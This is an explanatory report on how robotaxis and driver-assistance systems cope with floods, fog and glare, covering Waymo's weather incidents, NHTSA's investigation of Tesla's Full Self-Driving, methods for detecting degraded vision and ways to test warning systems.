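Both kinds of mistake can come from the same software. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 patches of standing water in a storm, and 20 of them are too deep to cross. A system that recognises 95 per cent of the deep patches and wrongly stops at 5 per cent of the shallow ones will drive into one deep patch and stop needlessly 499 times. Making it more cautious reduces the risk of driving into deep water but causes more needless stops. SFist (2026) guessed in May that Waymo's cars slowed without stopping because earlier versions had halted in traffic over small puddles. Waymo hasn't confirmed this, but it is consistent with that trade-off.

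Five days after the Oak Street incident, Waymo stopped service in San Francisco before the next storm. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that the company agreed to the pause because of heavy rain and unusually high tides.

### How Waymo prepares for rare weather

Six months before the San Antonio accident, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) described how the company prepares for winter. Its cars drive where snow is common, including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and by then had covered "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. On closed courses, engineers create situations such as losing grip on ice, and they simulate events too rare to wait for, such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. Waymo then limits the local conditions in which its cars may carry passengers.

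Targeted driving collects rare data efficiently, because a car sent to a snowy region may meet more snow in a week than one in Phoenix would in years. The distance is still small for proving safety. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 miles (80,000 km), and the cars had no failures at all, the rule of three would only put the failure rate in snow below one per 27,000 km. Waymo also says it used this driving to train its software, so those kilometres are weaker evidence of how the software handles snow that wasn't in its training data.

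Waymo has reported a far larger total distance of more than 100 million miles (160 million km) without a human driver. If 0.5 per cent of that had been in fog, as in the invented example, the fleet would have driven 800,000 km in those conditions, enough to apply the rule of three to a rate of one failure per 100,000 km. But Waymo's account doesn't give the actual share of driving in fog, the number of failures in fog or the software versions used.

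Engineers can simulate a scene as often as they want. The examples Waymo released with its world model in February 2026 include a tornado and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo says that most companies train their simulators only on their own driving data, while its model also draws on the general video used to train Genie 3. The Decoder notes that the model can therefore create situations Waymo's fleet has never encountered.

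Two months later, the car in San Antonio drove into a real flood. A generated video can show whether a network recognises water, but choosing the right response also requires knowing how deep the water is, how fast it flows and what it would do to the car. A model trained on video may produce a convincing flood without getting any of these right. Waymo hasn't published evidence on whether it had used simulated floods to test this decision before the accident.

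Real driving can supply some of the missing information. While its San Antonio service was closed to passengers, Waymo sent out cars with trained specialists on board for what it called validation testing. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that the company needs data on such situations, and that collecting it will probably take a lot of driving, some of it by human drivers.

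Suspending service, by contrast, reduces exposure to bad weather but doesn't change the failure rate in it. In the fog example, pausing for nine tenths of the foggy driving would cut fog's share of failures from 20 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Most of the remaining tenth would be in fog that nobody forecast. Smith called the pause in May responsible in the short term, but said that a robotaxi service eventually has to be able to work in bad weather. Pausing for weather also can't keep cars out of floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Waymo didn't answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to one.

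### What outsiders can check

Waymo's public statements differ in how much evidence people outside the company can examine:

| Waymo's statement | What outsiders can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow | Very little | How heavy the snow was, and how often the software failed |
| Its cars take cues from other road users | Individual rides, such as the one under the bridge in Atlanta | How often the cars use those cues correctly |
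| It simulates rare events | Published clips | Whether failures in simulation match failures on the road |
| It limits service in bad weather | When and where service stops | The limits themselves, and which roads the maps exclude |
| All 3,791 systems received the interim flood remedy | The filing with NHTSA | How much the remedy reduces the risk |

Even the filing describes the remedy only in general terms, and Local News Matters (2026) calls the software changes "unspecified". Passengers and bystanders have supplied much of the public evidence about what the cars do in floods. Their videos reliably show that a particular failure happened, but not how often such failures happen, because few people film a car that drives through a storm without trouble. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need the distance driven in each kind of weather and the number of failures, including those where a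 remote worker had to step in.

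## Recognising degraded vision while driving

A forecast can keep a robotaxi away from some storms, but a fog bank or dust cloud may not be forecast. Poor vision need not cause a crash if the driving system detects it early enough to slow the car or alert the driver. This task, called degradation detection, requires the system to recognise bad weather and to determine whether the cameras' range of vision is long enough for the car's current speed.

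### How early a warning must come

Suppose a network first detects a stopped vehicle at a distance d. The car is travelling at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a metres per second squared, so it needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop. Setting this equal to d gives the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

If a car detects a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead, starts braking one second later and slows at 6 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in time is 19.2 metres per second, or about 69 km/h. At 100 km/h, it would cover 28 of the 50 metres before braking and hit the vehicle at about 81 km/h.

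The table repeats the calculation for other distances. The wet-road column uses a friction coefficient of 0.25, which limits braking to 2.4 m/s². The visibility column assumes that the network needs a fifth of an object's clear-air contrast. This figure is invented, and the real one would differ between networks.

| Detection distance | Visibility | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
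|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47 m | 44 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 50 m | 93 m | 69 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 100 m | 186 m | 105 km/h | 71 km/h |
| 150 m | 279 m | 133 km/h | 89 km/h |

The car should already be down to the safe speed when it enters the fog. If the driver starts braking T seconds after the alert and slows at b, the alert has to come this far before the fog:

D = v₀T + (v₀² − v²)/(2b)

Here v₀ is the speed at the time of the alert and v is the safe speed. If a driver who has been watching the car steer itself needs three seconds to take over, then brakes fairly gently at 3 m/s², slowing from 100 to 69 km/h takes 150 metres, including the takeover time. The alert must therefore come 5.4 seconds before the car would reach the fog at its original speed. From 120 km/h, the distance is 224 metres and the alert must come 6.7 seconds before.

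A system that reacts only once the car is inside the fog is therefore too late, even if it reacts instantly. If the car starts braking automatically half a second after the system recognises the fog, the 150 metres shrink to 81. But a false alarm then makes the car brake for no reason, possibly with another vehicle close behind.

### Six ways to detect poor vision

| Method | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
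|---|---|---|---|
| Detection confidence | The detector's boxes and scores | A fall in confidence | Missed objects, which have no score |
| Visibility estimate | Brightness of objects at known distances | Visibility in metres | Fog further ahead, or a road with nothing to measure |
| Lens-blockage detector | Successive frames from one camera | A map of blocked areas | A thin, even film, or a car standing still |
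| Disagreement between networks | Results from two or more networks | A measure of how much they differ | Mistakes that the networks share |
| Test for unfamiliar input | The image, or a network's internal features | Distance from the training images | Familiar weather that still hides objects |
| Radar or lidar check | Objects found by the camera and by the other sensor | Objects that only one of them found | Conditions that impair both sensors |

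Confidence scores are the easiest signal to use because a detector already produces them, but they can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues show a night scene in which Faster R-CNN drew an accurate box around a train, with an IoU of 0.917, but labelled it a bus with a confidence of 0.999. The YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested gave much more reliable scores in real adverse weather, but even a detector with reliable scores gives none for the objects it misses.

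A detector's average confidence can rise when it misses vehicles. For example, a detector might report four cars in clear air with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. In fog, it scores the two nearest cars 0.85 and 0.7 and fails to detect the other two. The average rises to about 0.78, although the detector now misses half the cars. Comparing successive frames helps reveal such misses, because a car that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago can't have vanished. But this comparison can't reveal a vehicle that the network never detected.

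**Visibility estimates.** An estimate in metres is more useful because engineers can convert it to a safe speed or compare it with the network's measured capability boundary. However, an error in the estimate also produces an error in the speed. In the earlier example of a dark car in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, overestimating the fog's brightness by 10 steps out of 256 raises the estimated visibility to 188 metres. Under the same contrast assumption as in the speed table, the system would then allow 105 km/h instead of 92 km/h. The method also needs visible objects to measure, and the densest fog has the fewest of them.

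**Lens blockage.** Dirt or a drop on the glass stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. Software can therefore look for areas that hardly change as the car drives, although a clear sky or a plain road may also change little. The size of the blocked area is a poor guide to the danger. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 60 metres away is about 28 pixels tall. A round drop covering 0.2 per cent of a 1280 × 720 image is about 48 pixels across, which is enough to hide that person.

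**Disagreement** between two networks can reveal that fog is degrading their vision, but only if they miss different vehicles. Suppose each network misses 20 of 100 vehicles. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only about 4 and would disagree about 32, so the problem would be obvious. If both miss the same 20 faint vehicles, they agree about all 100. Many of their mistakes are likely to coincide if they use the same camera, because fog fades the same distant vehicles for both.

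**Tests for unfamiliar input** measure how far an image, or a network's internal representation of it, lies from the training images. Engineers have to choose the distance that triggers an alarm. If 5 per cent of ordinary clear images exceed it, a camera that takes ten images a second produces 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring the alarm condition to last a second removes many of them, but at 100 km/h the car covers another 28 metres in that time. If the training images include fog, foggy images no longer lie far from them, so the test can miss fog that hides the vehicle in front.

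**Radar and lidar.** Comparing camera output with another type of sensor can reveal a particular vehicle that every camera network has missed. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as more robust in bad weather than cameras or lidar, but able to provide only coarse shapes. Lidar is a weaker check in dense fog because fog shortens its range as well as the cameras'. When the sensors disagree, the system still has to decide which one is wrong.

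Error rates for the checks built into production cars are seldom public. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has asked Tesla for its rates.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while a human driver is supposed to supervise it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), put the number of vehicles with the software at about 2.4 million.

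On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The case then covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The new summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), defines the suspected defect as a failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

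A car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 148 metres before stopping if the driver needs three seconds to take over and then brakes at 6 m/s². The alert must therefore come at least 5.3 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at its original speed. If it comes one second before impact, the car is 28 metres away and will hit the obstacle before the driver starts braking.

Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Never detecting the vehicle is the harder error for a confidence check to catch, because there is no earlier detection to compare with.

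Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and it apparently would not have changed the other six.

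The nine crashes don't give a failure rate. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents. Nobody outside the company knows how far the cars have driven with FSD in fog or glare. The agency has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so even a full answer would not provide that distance.

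The case also covers only part of this report's subject. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions the car can't clear, and notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. But many rain effects that harm perception networks, such as streaks and wet roads, remain when the wipers are working.

### What the agency asked for in July 2026

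One of the 24 parts of the information request, dated 2 July 2026, asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density for each figure where Tesla knows it. NHTSA could use those distances to calculate safe speeds for a real car, as in the table above.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, then to issue an alert, and then to disengage. It wants to know whether the car brakes or steers before handing over control. For two versions of Tesla's "Vision Failsafe" software, it requests the number of correct warnings, missed warnings and false alarms, and how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust.

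NHTSA is also examining the alert itself. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency has asked for any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked Tesla to comment on 15 public statements, including one in which the company posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 parts, including those on photon counting and individual crashes, but kept the 12 August deadline for the detection distances (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, NHTSA, 2026). The answers don't appear to be public, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

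### Photon counting and FSD v15

Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. It gave NHTSA a presentation on the feature in July 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked the agency to withhold the marked contents, including data recorded in low visibility, arguing that publication would help competitors. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's March summary of the first stage, reports Tesla's April claim, but the agency did not know then which cars had the feature.

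The name suggests the network works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a finished picture. Ordinary image processing compresses very bright areas, so raw data could preserve more detail near the sun, except in pixels that have reached their maximum value.

In fog, the random arrival of light sets another limit. If a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N between exposures. Suppose a pixel collects 10,000 photons, giving a variation of about 100, and a car in clear air would differ from its background by 5,000 photons. At a distance equal to the visibility, 5 per cent of that difference remains, or 250 photons, which is still measurable. At twice that distance, only about 12 photons remain, far less than the variation. Averaging over many pixels helps, but a distant car covers few of them. Raw data could therefore extend a camera's range in fog,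 but the system would still need to detect when that range is too short.

Tesla began releasing FSD v15 to customers on 21 November 2026. The company says this version cuts the rate of critical interventions, when a human must step in, by a factor of 25. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, notes that Tesla has published neither the underlying rate nor the data. A Chinese summary of the announcement by 奇闻风向标 (2026), *特斯拉FSD v15推出 安全关键性能提升25倍*, also lists better detection of standing water and more natural speeds in bad weather. Without separate figures for fog and glare, outsiders can't tell whether v15 fixes the problem that NHTSA is investigating.

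### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that a second kind of sensor can make a car less safe. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". The argument has some merit, because both simple ways of combining the sensors have drawbacks. If a car brakes whenever either the camera or the radar indicates an obstacle, it misses fewer real obstacles but also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when they agree, it misses any obstacle that either sensor misses.

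The other argument for cameras is cost. In April 2025, Musk estimated that a Tesla costs perhaps 20 to 25 per cent as much as a Waymo (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* transcript, 2025). Cheaper cars can reach more roads and collect more examples of rare conditions. Tesla (2025) told shareholders that it uses "a camera-only architecture with neural networks".

In the same messages, Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Fred Lambert, the Electrek editor who received the messages, replied that it did, and writes that such radar is now common. Tesla hasn't published a direct comparison of its software with and without radar in the same fog, but NHTSA has asked for the company's tests in reduced visibility from before and after it switched to cameras alone.

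TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, from August 2026, reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, thinks cameras alone can only roughly match a human driver. He argues that a fully autonomous service needs lidar and radar to do better. Dolgov accepts that people can drive using only their eyes, but people also crash in fog, so their ability to drive without lidar doesn't show that cameras are enough for such a service.

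Systems with several sensors generally perform better in tests. In the simulated snow tests described earlier, systems that combined cameras with lidar scored far higher than camera-only detectors. Yan and colleagues found a smaller benefit in question answering, where adding lidar to the camera images raised a general vision-language model's accuracy from 64 to 73 per cent on real night scenes and from 56 to 63 per cent on real rainy ones. A driving model trained only on camera images gained nothing, so an extra sensor helps only if the network has learned to use it.

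The Tesla crashes show that the company's camera-based warning system failed, but not that radar would have prevented them. NHTSA has asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would have helped, but the document's contents aren't public. Waymo's flood recall shows that a car with more sensors can still make the wrong decision.

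The strongest reason to add a second sensor is to check the cameras, because it can reveal objects that are missing from the image. A camera-only car can compensate by slowing down whenever it might be missing something, but then its safety depends on how reliably it detects those moments.

### Whether AI models recognise what cannot be seen

Some developers want vision-language models to explain scenes or help choose actions. In July 2026, Yan and colleagues released ObsDriveBench, which tests whether these models recognise the limits of their input in bad weather. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real recordings from K-Radar, a driving dataset with camera, lidar and radar data.

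Questions on "observability awareness" test whether the model can tell how clearly a given sensor shows an object, which sensor shows it best, and whether the sensors agree. Other questions require the model to identify a risk, judge whether a path is safe, or choose an action when visibility is poor. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Observability | Identifying the risk | Judging a path | Choosing a cautious action |
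|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 68.3 | 72.3 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 43.7 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B after training (ObsDrive) | 65.3 | 61.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models can tell that caution is needed but not what exactly is dangerous. The high scores for caution may not show even that models can tell when it is needed. If caution is nearly always the right answer to those questions, a model that always chooses it would score almost 100 per cent without recognising poor visibility, but would brake constantly in a car.

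The low observability scores are better evidence of a weakness, but bad weather may not be its main cause. When judging how clearly the sensors showed objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher in fog (57.4 per cent) than in normal weather (56.2). Of the 11 ready-made models with results for each type of weather, only four did best in normal weather. Two of those four have the same scores as each other in all five conditions, which looks like a copying error. The models seem to do poorly on these questions in any weather, perhaps because they receive the lidar and radar data as unfamiliar pictures. On questions about the camera alone, Gemini scored 63.8 per cent and GPT-5 48.8.

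Two open models wrote the first version of the labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models under test, refined it. People with doctoral-level training then checked the questions and accepted 99.96 per cent of those on observability. The labels could still favour Gemini if they reflect how it judges unclear cases.

Training raised the smaller model's observability score by more than 21 points, so models can learn at least some of this skill. Its score for judging paths rose from 52 to 98 per cent after the first stage of training, which used only normal weather. Such a large gain suggests that the path questions may follow a pattern a model can learn without understanding the road.

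### How to test a warning system

Testers first have to define when a warning is necessary. A good rule requires one whenever the car's stopping distance exceeds the distance at which its network reliably detects a vehicle or pedestrian. Requiring a warning in "fog" would be too vague, because a car at 40 km/h may be safe in fog where one at 100 km/h is not. Testers can measure the detection distance by driving towards a target at several visibilities, with a visibility meter beside the road. They should repeat this by day and at night, and in glare, dust and spray, because a system tuned for fog may not recognise those conditions.

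Each test run has one of four results: a warning in time, a late warning, no warning, or an unnecessary warning. The invented results below are for a car approaching fog banks at 100 km/h, with 100 runs at each visibility level. They use the same assumptions as before about contrast, driver response and braking.

| Visibility in the fog | Warning needed before the fog | In time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
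| 150 m | 102 m (3.7 s) | 58 | 20 | 22 |
| 100 m | 145 m (5.2 s) | 49 | 42 | 9 |
| 50 m | 184 m (6.6 s) | 31 | 68 | 1 |

The share of warnings that arrive in time is a more useful figure than the miss rate or the average lead time, which don't show how often this system warns too late. The system misses the fewest warnings in the thickest fog, only one in a hundred. But thick fog also requires the earliest warning, because the car has to slow down the most, and there the system is late in more than two thirds of the runs.

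Testing for false warnings requires separate runs in which visibility is good enough for the car to stop in time. With 300 metres of visibility, for example, this car could stop in time from 138 km/h on a dry road, so a warning at 100 km/h is unnecessary. Even a low false-warning rate can produce many false warnings, because most driving takes place in good visibility. Suppose poor visibility affects 100 of every 20,000 minutes of driving, and the system warns in 95 of them. If it also warns in 1 per cent of the other minutes, it produces 199 false warnings, so about two thirds of its warnings are false. Drivers may then learn to ignore the warnings. Reducing the rate to 0.1 per cent cuts the share of false warnings to about 17 per cent.

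Engineers can reduce false warnings by raising the threshold or waiting for more frames, but either change can cause missed or late warnings. Testers should therefore report results at several thresholds and repeat the full set of tests after each software update. In its request, NHTSA asks Tesla what the company changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real problems.

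No single test method is enough. A 30-metre fog chamber is too short to reproduce the approach to a fog bank that the system must recognise from 184 metres away. Simulation or edited video can reproduce it, but the result depends on how realistic the artificial fog is. Testers can use recordings of real fog banks to check the software's timing, and a test track to see what drivers do after an alert. The track tests should use ordinary drivers who don't know when the alert will come, because an engineer waiting for it will respond much faster than someone who has trusted the car for an hour.
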